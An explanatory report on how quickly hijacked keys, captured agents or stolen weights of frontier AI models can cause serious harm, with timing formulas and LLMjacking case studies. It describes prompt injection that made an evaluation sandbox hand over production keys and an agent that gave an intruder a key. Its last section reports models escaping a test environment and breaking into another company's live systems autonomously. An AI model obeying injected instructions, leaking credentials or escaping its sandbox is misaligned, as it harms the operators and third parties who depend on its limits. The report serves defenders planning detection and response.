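# How long unauthorized control of a frontier AI model must last to cause serious harm

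## What is being timed, and how to calculate it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most people and companies use such a model through its developer, which decides who may have an account, screens some requests and can close accounts that break the rules. Unauthorized control begins when someone with no right to the model uses it anyway, by hijacking a customer's access, stealing the model itself or taking over an agent, a program that acts for a customer with the model's help. The developer or the customer can often end that control soon after learning of it, but by then the intruder may have had enough time to cause harm that no longer depends on controlling the model. The minimum time this takes determines how quickly the developer must detect and stop the intrusion.

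### Weights, inference, keys and agents

A model is a set of weights, an enormous list of numbers that training adjusts until they turn inputs into useful outputs. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who can read the files can copy them. Inference means running the model, when a computer takes a prompt, calculates with the weights and produces an answer. For a frontier model this takes racks of specialized chips, so customers almost always send their prompts to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive answers without getting access to the weights.

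A customer's software reaches those servers through an application programming interface, or API. It identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string sent with every request. The server checks the key, answers the request and bills the account. The key alone doesn't distinguish the customer from a thief who has copied it. When someone logs in through a browser, the browser sends a session token, which does the same job until it expires.

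A model by itself only produces output. An agent scaffold is the software that turns that output into action. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model responds with a request, such as to open a file. The scaffold opens the file using credentials its owner has supplied, feeds the contents back to the model, and repeats the loop until the task is done. A coding agent built this way may hold passwords to a company's source code and cloud servers, and an office agent may have access to someone's mailbox.

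### Three routes to unauthorized control

An intruder who runs the model through a stolen key, session or account has hijacked inference, and can send prompts and receive answers at the customer's expense. The model still runs on its owner's servers, so any filters, usage limits and logs that apply to the customer also apply to the intruder. Revocation, which disables the key, token, session or account, ends the access, but the intruder keeps the answers already received.

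An intruder who takes over an agent gains the agent's existing permissions, possibly without ever seeing a key or password. Controlling what the agent reads can be enough, because the scaffold carries out the model's requests with the owner's credentials. Ending the intruder's access may require both the developer and the agent's owner. The developer can cut off the agent's access to the model, but the owner has to cancel the credentials for mailboxes, code and servers. An intruder who has copied those credentials can keep using them without the model.

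Someone who steals a model's weights needs chips and people able to run it, but nothing further from the developer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when someone puts a deployed model to dangerous use: block users, limit how many outputs they get per hour, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. All of these work only while the developer controls access, so the paper excludes openly released models from its scheme. The developer doesn't control access to a stolen copy either, so these measures wouldn't work on it.

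Company safety policies draw part of this distinction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve cover safeguards on deployed models, and eleven separately cover the security of model weights. METR lists nine elements, and none is devoted to customers' stolen keys or captured agents, even though a quick cutoff can do the most good on those two routes.

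In ordinary misuse, a paying customer who is entitled to use a model breaks the terms of use, for example by asking it to help with a break-in. The developer has to recognize a bad request from a known account, whereas in a hijacking it has to recognize that the wrong person is using a good account. Misuse cases are still evidence of how fast a hijacker could act, because the model works equally fast for both. If a customer with a frontier model got from a first prompt to a stolen database in a given number of hours, a hijacker with the same model and skill could do it as quickly. The public record consists mostly of misuse cases. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies that describe malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

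Detection times do not carry over in the same way. A hijacker hides inside a real customer's traffic, which may delay detection, but the customer may notice a strange bill and raise the alarm sooner. Published cases include only operations that somebody caught, so the quickest and quietest ones are probably missing.

### Levels of harm

The lowest level is financial loss from stolen computing. For example, if a small firm's key leaks on a Friday and the thief resells access over the weekend, the firm might find a bill for tens of thousands of dollars on Monday. The loss falls on the firm or its supplier and stops growing when the key stops working.

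Serious harm means harm to people, organizations or infrastructure well beyond the cost of the stolen computing. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), a study of the timing of publicly disclosed breaches, includes an example of this scale that did not involve AI. The breach, from November 2013, hit an organization with more than 100,000 employees and cost it $148 million in business disruption, $77 million in legal and regulatory costs and $18 million in response and recovery. An intruder who used a hijacked model to do the same would have caused serious harm, though far less than the legal threshold for catastrophe.

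California wrote that threshold into law in September 2025. AGORA's copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figures. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

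Company definitions range from that level to far above it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026, the company said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The older framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and leaves the statutory thresholds to separate documents. Two labs could each promise to prevent catastrophe and mean events that differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more.

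The statutory figures are the most useful for timing, but only as a measure of the size of the harm. The legal definition also depends on how the harm came about. It covers a cyberattack only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so a hijacker who directs the model step by step might fall outside it however large the damage. Influence operations are not on the list. Under the California act, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The act's deadlines are no guide to response speed either, because they start only when somebody discovers the problem. A developer then has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

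### The point of no return

The time to harm runs from when the intruder gains control to the point of no return, after which ending the intruder's access no longer prevents the harm. It includes any time the intruder does nothing, such as the days before a stolen key is sold.

The point of no return is a narrower idea than irreversible harm, which some safety policies use. OpenAI, for example, tracks a risk only if it meets several criteria, one of which is being immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Past the point of no return, the lab's own cutoff no longer works, but other people may still be able to limit the damage. For example, a hospital can restore its records from backups, and the police can make an arrest. The cutoff is the remedy whose speed the lab can choose.

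The harm may come long after the unauthorized control ends. Someone who needs a model's help with a laboratory problem might get every useful answer in one afternoon and then spend months on the lab work. If the developer revokes the access key the next morning, it will have recorded an intrusion of less than a day and no damage, but the cutoff will have prevented nothing. The gap can be even longer when someone steals the model's weights. Ending the thief's access to the developer's network helps only if it happens before a usable copy has left the network, regardless of how or when the thief later uses it.

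Some harm happens all at once, and some accumulates. A program that encrypts a company's servers does nearly all of its damage when it runs. A cutoff before then may save everything, provided that it also reaches any foothold the intruder has set up outside the model, but a later cutoff saves nothing. When an intruder copies customer records hour by hour, the damage grows over time, and a cutoff at any point saves the records not yet copied. In the November 2013 breach, the first data left after two weeks and discovery took a month. An alert in the first ten days could have saved all of the data and, if the data left at an even rate, an alert on day 21 could have saved roughly half.

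Accumulating harm has no natural point of no return, so whoever sets the targets has to decide how large a loss counts as serious. The time to harm is then the time it takes to reach that loss. If an intruder copies 10,000 records an hour and the threshold is 30,000 records, the time to harm is three hours of copying plus the time the intruder took to reach the database.

### The timing rule

Two spans of time belong to the defender. Detection latency runs from the start of unauthorized control to the first alert that someone acts on. Cutoff time runs from that alert to the end of all the intruder's access. The rule is that the two together must be shorter than the time to harm:

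detection latency + cutoff time < time to harm

Security people have used versions of this rule for decades. Winn Schwartau, who proposed Time Based Security in 1999, writes it as P > D + R, meaning that the time a protection holds must exceed the time to detect an attack plus the time to react. In his jewelry store example, the alarm and the police together take 121 seconds. If the window breaks at once, robbers who leave within two minutes get away with the jewels, but if the glass holds for more than 121 seconds, the police arrive before the robbers get in.

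Guards of nuclear material follow the same principle. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls it timely detection, which means that the response must take less time than the intruder still needs when the first alarm goes off. The slides also define a critical detection point, the last place on an intruder's path where an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. The equivalent for a hijacked model is the latest useful alert, which comes before the point of no return by the length of the cutoff time. If the point of no return comes at three hours and revocation takes 30 minutes, the latest useful alert is at two hours and 30 minutes. An alert one minute later is too late, even though the intruder has not finished.

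Fast detection is not enough if no one is available to respond. Farhang and Grossklags open with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight to Rome in February 2014. He told ground control, so detection took almost no time. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort because the air force did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays. A lab has the same problem if its alerts arrive in seconds but the only engineer who can disable a large customer's account is asleep.

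Data on these quantities is often reported using two similar terms from network security, dwell time and breakout time. Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before being discovered. It resembles detection latency, but it ends at discovery even if nobody acts, whereas detection latency continues until someone acts on a discovery. The alert that leads to action sometimes comes from outsiders. According to an account from the RSA Conference, a security-industry event, the retailer Target acted on its breach only after a bank employee had tipped off the journalist Brian Krebs. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. It is usually much shorter than the time to harm and serves as an early marker of harm, because after breakout the defender has an unknown number of machines to clean instead of one. The section on cyber harm gives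 measured values.

### A simple probability model

Nobody knows in advance when an alert will come, so a target has to be a probability. The simplest model assumes that detection is equally likely in every hour, given that it has not happened yet. If the mean detection latency is 240 hours, the chance of an alert in any one hour is about 1 in 240. The chance that an intruder is still unnoticed after a time t is then exp(−t / mean detection latency), where exp is the exponential function. The alert has to come early enough to leave room for the cutoff, so the time available for detection is the time to harm minus the cutoff time. This gives

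chance of prevention = 1 − exp(−(time to harm − cutoff time) / mean detection latency)

as long as the time to harm is longer than the cutoff time. If it is shorter, the chance is zero.

If the time to harm is three hours and the cutoff time is 30 minutes, two and a half hours remain for detection. With a mean detection latency of ten days, the chance of prevention is 1 − exp(−2.5/240), or about 1%. It rises to about 10% with a mean of one day and about 92% with a mean of one hour.

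The same formula shows where effort pays. With the ten-day mean, an instant cutoff would raise the chance of prevention only from 1.0% to 1.2%, so a lab that detects slowly gains almost nothing from revoking keys faster. With the one-hour mean the cutoff starts to matter: at two hours instead of 30 minutes, the chance falls from 92% to 63%. (The section on response targets has a table for other combinations.)

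Harm that accumulates at a steady rate needs a different calculation. The expected loss is the hourly rate multiplied by the sum of the mean detection latency and the cutoff time, both in hours. If 10,000 records are stolen each hour from the moment control begins, a mean detection latency of one hour and a cutoff time of 30 minutes give an average loss of 15,000 records. With a mean latency of ten days, the average loss is about 2.4 million records, if that many are available.

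### Where the model misleads

Real detection times do not follow a constant rate. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware incidents up to 2016 with an exact discovery time, which averaged 198 days. The table compares the share of incidents discovered by certain times with the share the constant-rate model predicts from the same mean.

| Time since the intrusion began | Share discovered | Share the model predicts |
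|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 23% | 10% |
| 60 days | 33% | 26% |
| 198 days | 72% | 63% |

Defenders found more than twice as many intrusions in the first 20 days as the model predicts, probably because the average mixes intrusions that set off an alarm early with others that stay hidden for years. The longest case, at six years, adds about two weeks to the mean by itself. These figures are too old to show current detection speeds, but their uneven distribution is a reason not to judge a lab by its mean detection latency. The relevant measure is the share of intrusions it catches in the time available, which can differ widely between two labs with the same mean.

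The fastest discovery among the 150 breaches took ten hours, so an attack with a three-hour time to harm would have succeeded before any of these defenders discovered it. The sample somewhat underrepresents fast discoveries, because an intrusion stopped within an hour seldom becomes a publicly disclosed breach. But in the four cases that give exact figures for both the first data theft and the discovery, data had left before anyone discovered the intrusion.

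Intruders also choose how and when to act. During the quiet phase, an intruder who keeps to the customer's usual volume and working hours is less likely to be detected than one who rushes. Striking on a holiday also lengthens the cutoff time, which the formula treats as fixed. In the worst case, the defender discovers the intrusion only through the harm itself, as when a company learns of it from a ransom note. The chance of prevention is then zero, which would not be apparent from a short mean detection latency.

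The time to harm also varies, and using its average overstates the share of intruders the lab would stop. Suppose half of all intruders need one hour and half need five. The average is three hours, and with a 30-minute cutoff and a one-hour mean detection latency, the formula again gives 92%. Applied to each group separately, the formula gives 99% for the slow intruders and 39% for the fast ones, or 69% overall. A lab should therefore use the time needed by the fastest intruder it considers realistic. To stop 90% of the intruders who need only an hour, with the same cutoff, it would need a mean detection latency of about 13 minutes.

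## Hijacked access: how soon stolen keys are used and how long they keep working

Thieves run large language models (LLMs) at other people's expense often enough that the security industry has a name for it, LLMjacking. Most of them want computing to use or sell, and the known harm is usually limited to the victim's bill. Their cases still show how soon stolen keys are used and how long they keep working, and an attacker who intended worse harm would have had the same amount of time.

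### From leak to first use

Programmers often publish keys by accident, for example by leaving them in code they share. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro leaked keys on purpose to find out how quickly strangers would try to use them. The researchers set up a few accounts with Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to AI models as well as storage and servers. They posted working keys to these accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and developer forums on Reddit, and logged every attempt to use them. The first attempt came an average of 17 minutes after a leak, and nine minutes after in the fastest case.

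Most of the attempts came from scripts, though some seemed to come from a person with a web browser. One intruder began by looking up how much the account was spending, and another by checking nine times in a row which models were available. The intruders then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys.

The experiment therefore measures the time to a first attempt, but not how long a thief could have kept using the key. It also involved only a few accounts, leaked in places that thieves search constantly. Even so, periodic checks are far too slow to find a leak within 17 minutes. A company that searches public sites for its own keys once a day will find a leak after 12 hours on average, by which time strangers have typically been trying the key for more than 11 hours.

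Some thieves need no key because the AI server has been left open to the internet without a password. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes decoys, known as honeypots, that imitated such servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. In this campaign, automated scanners listed open servers, other machines tested them two to eight hours later on average, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price.

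The 35,000 sessions measure interest, not successful thefts, since one intruder can open thousands of sessions. Companies also tend to run smaller, freely available models on servers like these, so the two-to-eight-hour delay is weaker evidence about frontier models than Entro's 17 minutes.

### Days of quiet testing

A stolen key that works may go unused for days. In October 2026, at least nine companies that host software for AI developers disclosed break-ins in which intruders searched for customers' stored keys. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) traces what happened to two of the stolen keys, both for Amazon's cloud.

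Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested keys from several organizations in a one-minute sweep. The tester first requested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, the less capable Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day. The requests on the two keys came about a minute apart, probably because one program was checking that both still worked.

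On the fourth day, the intruder tried one of the keys on a long list of models from different developers. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and the bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. The intruder made about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, and roughly 90% of them succeeded before the key stopped working.

By then, the key had been in unauthorized hands for almost five and a half days. An alert during the first four would have prevented nearly all of the stolen usage, but an alarm set to catch sudden surges would not have gone off in that time. Some thieves deliberately avoid such alarms. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a group that tested keys from GitHub with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

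The quiet phase is also long enough for some kinds of harm. A hundred requests a day would be too few for a large automated break-in but plenty for someone with a list of laboratory questions. The sweep itself was probably the best chance of an early alert. Each customer could see only one odd request, but the company running the servers could see one stranger trying several unrelated customers' keys within a minute. That company was Amazon, not the models' developers, so a lab that sells through cloud partners depends partly on those partners to detect stolen keys.

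### Half a million requests in eight hours

Bulk use can be even faster. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transportation companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Cabra cites an earlier estimate of $46,000 a day.

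In the fastest case, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. Markovic reports that this left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the same two figures but does not say they describe the same incident. If they do, each request cost about $2 and the victim lost roughly $2,000 a minute, so the victim would have lost about $60,000 even if access had been cut off after 30 minutes.

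Intruders most often got in with a stolen credential for the victim's cloud account, which can do much more than an ordinary API key. In several incidents, the intruder used it to turn on AI services the victim had never activated, so the victim had no normal usage for comparison and probably nobody watching. One group also used a fake portal to persuade people to paste in data from a logged-in session. The data contained an active session token, which let the group in without a password or a second login step.

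In a method the study calls "burn and rotate", another intruder created short-lived service accounts (accounts for software instead of people) and deleted them after use, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing. An alert about one of these accounts may arrive after the account is gone. Even if the victim disables an account in time, the intruder can create another, so the cutoff time runs until the victim finds and closes the access used to create them.

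Slower thefts can go on for weeks. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an intruder stole a key from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and used up $600,000 of credits in three weeks. A researcher had put AI agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the login software left the server open to the internet for several days. The intruder got the key by asking an agent for it. METR's routine evaluations made the extra usage easier to miss, and METR wasn't paying for the credits, which a developer had donated. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters also used one stolen key for about three weeks, to carry out break-ins that the section on cyber harm describes.

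### The resale market

Thieves often supply stolen access to other people. The Google study found that one set of criminals breaks into companies and another runs what it calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen keys and sell access to the models. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the study's forecast of "a growing illicit resale marketplace". The thief who made the 500,000 requests was supplying a Mixer called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and the Google researchers believe that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

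Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same trade from a developer's side. Brokers buy keys and session tokens from thieves and pass them to resellers, who use each one until it runs out and then replace it. Some buyers don't get a frontier model. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that ran on a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

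When a stolen key is resold, the harm can come days after the theft. Suppose a thief steals a key on Monday and tests it within half an hour, a reseller adds it to the pool on Friday, and an attacker subscribes on Saturday. The unauthorized control began on Monday, so the defenders have had five days to notice it before the attacker sends a prompt. If they don't notice it by then, they have only the time the attacker spends working, which can be short because a subscriber doesn't have to find, steal or test a key.

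Revoking a key also does less to stop a reseller's subscriber than a lone thief. Jet Night has announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys, but a reseller with other keys in stock can move its customers to those. An operation that needs ten hours of uninterrupted control could use five keys in succession, even if each victim revoked its key after two hours. To stop the operation, the company running the model would have to recognize the same user on all five keys and count the time from the first.

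An attacker's requests are hard to pick out when many subscribers share a key, because they may be a few hundred among half a million and all appear under a legitimate customer's name. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing AI access would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". The published resale cases mostly involve large bills, but a reseller has little reason to ask what its customers are doing.

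### A month of break-ins

In the clearest case of serious harm from stolen keys, a single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, spent a month in the spring of 2026 attacking European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them, using stolen keys throughout. The hacktivist obtained the keys without a reseller, by building a scanner that found them in publicly available software packages, and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

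Claude did much of the technical work. It helped to develop a way into websites through a previously undocumented flaw, which worked on at least four victims, and the hacktivist used a set of AI agents to explore targets and review code. Of 42 targets, the hacktivist got inside at least 14. The stolen material included:

- an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database copies, with records of party donors and members
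- about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including users' political opinions
- a mailbox of 15,000 messages
- student applications, some of them from minors
- data from a payment provider

The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, including national health identifiers, and built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. This is serious harm, though nothing suggests it came near the legal threshold for catastrophe.

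The whole campaign lasted a month, but that is not how long it took to cause harm. Fourteen break-ins in a month is about one every two days, so if they were evenly spaced, the first victim had an intruder within days. Cutting off access halfway through might have spared half of the victims. It would have helped those already breached less, because the hacktivist had left a hidden way back into one system and tampered with the backups so that restoring them would also restore the intruder's access. Revoking keys also could not protect people whose personal data was already public.

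A month of control does not mean that any one key worked for a month. The hacktivist had several keys, and their owners may have revoked some during that time. A lab that recorded only how long each key stayed active could have concluded that its customers were responding reasonably well.

### Two weeks with a restricted model

GTG-50029 used models that any customer can buy. In April 2026, a group on the chat platform Discord used a contractor's access to get into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, on the day the company announced it. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported the case two weeks later, but reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

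Two weeks of control over one of the most capable models available thus led to no known harm. The group's intentions explain this outcome better than any defense does. Detection latency and cutoff time totaled at least two weeks, so under the timing rule any attack that needed less time would have succeeded. At its average rate, the GTG-50029 campaign would have broken into six or seven organizations in two weeks, using less capable models.

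Restricting a model still reduces the number of keys that a thief can steal. The October intruder who tried a long list of models on one stolen key got an answer from every model except Fable. But a thief needs only one poorly secured account with access, and some of these accounts are at contractors whose security the lab doesn't run. Hostile groups are already looking for such accounts. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. All its attempts failed. The group wanted the kind of access that the Discord users had, though those users apparently did nothing harmful with it.

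### Why a large bill is a poor measure of harm

Victims and journalists most often report the size of the bill, which has little to do with how much harm the intruder caused.

| Case | Length of access or heavy use | Cost of the usage | Reported harm beyond the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's supplier, as Markovic reports it | Under eight hours | Nearly $1 million | None |
| Three developers in Mexico | Two days | About $82,000 | None |
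| Mythos Preview | At least two weeks | Unknown | None |
| METR | Three weeks | $600,000 in free credits | None |
| GTG-50029 | One month | Unknown | At least 14 organizations breached and personal data published |

*A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, by Maruccia, describes the case of a three-person company of Mexican developers. The developers say they normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models, until someone ran up the $82,000 bill in February 2026 by using their key to generate images and text. The bill could have been disastrous for the company, but there is no report that the intruder attacked anyone else.

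A bill depends on how much the model is used and its price, and the heaviest users tend to want the computing or the output itself. Resellers serve as many subscribers as they can. Another heavy use is distillation, which means training a rival model on a better model's answers. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the companies breached in October 2026, said the intruders wanted access for this purpose. Someone who wants help with a single break-in or a laboratory problem may need far fewer requests. Even at $2 each, 120 requests a day would cost $240 a day, which a large company might never notice.

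The bill also leaves out harm from whatever else the intruder stole. One of the October victims, the hosting company Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy note that intruders at another victim, Railway, allegedly used stored credentials to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. Cutting off access to the AI models would not have prevented either loss.

A sudden rise in spending is still a useful alarm because it often reveals a stolen key. Spending caps, which the Google study recommends, can also limit the customer's loss. But a cap high enough for a company's normal work won't stop an intruder who needs only a small part of it. A lab that ranks its alerts by cost would also investigate that intruder last.

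## Hijacked agents: why existing permissions shorten the time to harm

Someone who takes over a company's AI agent may already be inside the company's systems, with the agent's logins, its tools and often its memory of earlier work. Someone who has only a stolen API key can ask a model how to break into the company, but still has to carry out the break-in.

### Stages the intruder can skip

In an ordinary break-in, the intruder has to find a way in, learn what the network contains and get the right permissions before doing any damage. The damage can then take only minutes. A hijacked agent can save the intruder some of the earlier work, depending on the permissions it already has. The table compares a stolen key with two agents, one that can only search and read a company's documents and one that can also deploy code (put new software into live service) or pay bills.

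| What the intruder needs | Stolen key only | Agent that reads documents | Agent that deploys code or pays bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way into the company | Still to find | In hand | In hand |
| Knowledge of what is stored where | Still to gather | Can ask the agent | Can ask the agent |
| Permission to change systems or move money | Still to obtain | Still to obtain | In hand |
| Earliest serious harm | After a full break-in | When enough confidential material has left | At the first damaging deployment or payment |

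If the document reader can send out 1,200 files an hour and the company considers the loss of 30,000 files serious, the time to harm is 25 hours. The paying agent might need ten minutes to make one ruinous payment. With a mean detection latency of one day and a cutoff time of 30 minutes, the formula from the first section gives a 64% chance of preventing the harm from the document reader and no chance of preventing the harm from the paying agent. Faster detection alone would not help with the paying agent, because the cutoff takes longer than the payment.

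The owner can lengthen the time to harm by limiting what the agent may do. If the company holds every large payment for two hours, the intruder needs two hours and ten minutes. That raises the chance of prevention to only 7% if detection takes a day on average, but to 81% if it takes an hour. The hold has to be part of the payment system, since an intruder who controls the agent can tell it to ignore a hold written into its instructions.

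An intruder can also cause harm through a read-only agent in less than the 25 hours, because company files often contain passwords and keys, and reading one takes seconds. The intruder who used up METR's credits got the key by asking an agent for it. An owner can rely on the longer time only after making sure that the agent cannot reach any working credentials.

An intruder without a login can use prompt injection, which means putting instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent treats them as part of its task. The intruder's control may last only for that task, so it can end before anyone can revoke a session.

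### From one test system to thirty companies

The criminal group that tried to reach an unreleased Claude model used this method. The group, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and had tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data it stole from one victim.

The group then turned to the AI industry, starting with a vendor that had an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The group injected instructions that made the sandbox output its credentials, including the production keys that the vendor's live services used to access models from several providers. Because these keys were already in the sandbox, the group did not have to search the vendor's network for them.

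From then on, the group's software automatically used the vendor's keys instead of the group's own, and it kept attacking both the vendor and unrelated targets. The group had gone from controlling an agent to hijacking inference. To end this, the vendor had to revoke its keys with every provider as well as repair the sandbox.

In its follow-on campaign against roughly thirty AI companies, the group reused the approach that had worked, with slight changes for each target. The campaign took about four days, an average of one company about every three hours, though the group probably worked on several at once. At that pace, if the first target had taken a day to notice and warn the others, the group would already have attacked seven or eight companies.

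The campaign is better evidence of how fast an attack can spread than of how fast it causes serious harm. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty lost anything, and the group tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, none of which worked. Anthropic also saw several other attackers use the same method, prompt injection, to take production keys from services built on other companies' models.

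### Five months of preparation, nearly four hours of theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used one of the company's own AI tools for part of the attack, but only after months of other work. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives dates and times from Binance's report.

| Date | What the intruders did |
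|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the wallet team through a fake developer tool |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview |
| October 20 | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers |
| October 29, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged in to one wallet engineer's machine, then used credentials stolen from the other engineer to deploy software and launch the attack |
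| October 29, 20:05 to 20:09 | Emptied the first wallets |

The months before October 20 suggest that hijacking a company's AI tool isn't always quick. The intruders first needed a foothold inside Binance, and their first attempt failed. Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the intruders had learned who worked on the wallets. The second attempt took several rounds of interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

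The intruders then used the AI tool to get into two more machines in one day. One belonged to the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June, so they had undone a successful defense. That machine held a token with permission to deploy software, and nine days later the intruders used the token to reach the service that approves transfers. An intruder who had started with control of the tool could have skipped everything before October 20.

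These intruders took nine days, which may be longer than they needed. On the last day, they went from logging in to moving money in under three hours, if all the times are in the same time zone. Disabling only the AI tool on October 21 would probably have prevented nothing, because by the end of October 20 the intruders controlled two engineers' machines and no longer depended on the tool. A full cleanup of all three machines could still have prevented the theft a week later.

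The published accounts describe it only as an internal AI tool, so it may not have been an agent running on a frontier model. The case still shows how much time a trusted tool with broad access can save an intruder, whatever model it uses.

The theft was an accumulating harm, and Binance's slow cutoff made it much worse. The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, alerted the company (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left, and further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours (Radar Digital, 2026, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*). Binance said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the intruders' access.

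About 94% of the money therefore went out after the first transfers. A cutoff within minutes of the alert could have saved most of it, even though Binance had missed the intruders for weeks. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* the next day that its partners had frozen about $3 billion, which it later revised to $2.85 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, and North Korea denies it.

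### Twelve hours to reach Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral used its own agents, not hijacked ones, and worked under a program in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its security, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The test gives a measure of how long someone without any permissions needs to reach such systems. Someone who hijacked an office agent with existing permissions could save that time.

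Cathedral's agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, but said they never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

Anthropic also objects that the 12 hours cover only the successful phase, because Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it followed good research practice by minimizing its access to data.

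If Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, the whole effort took days. But 12 hours is a better estimate for an attacker who tries the suppliers' software first. Someone who hijacked an agent that answers employees' questions about pay might need even less time, because the agent would already have access to the salary records.

Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That is much faster than most of the responses to stolen keys in the previous section. But "the same day" can mean anything from minutes to almost 24 hours, and the agents needed less than 12 hours. To show that its response was fast enough, a lab has to publish the times of the entry, the alert and the cutoff.

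### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026 the public learned that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Although no outsider had hijacked the models, the incidents show what an agent can do without a person choosing each step, and how long its developer can take to notice.

OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped an isolated test environment during a hacking test called ExploitGym and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to InfoQ (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* says the models carried out the breach autonomously.

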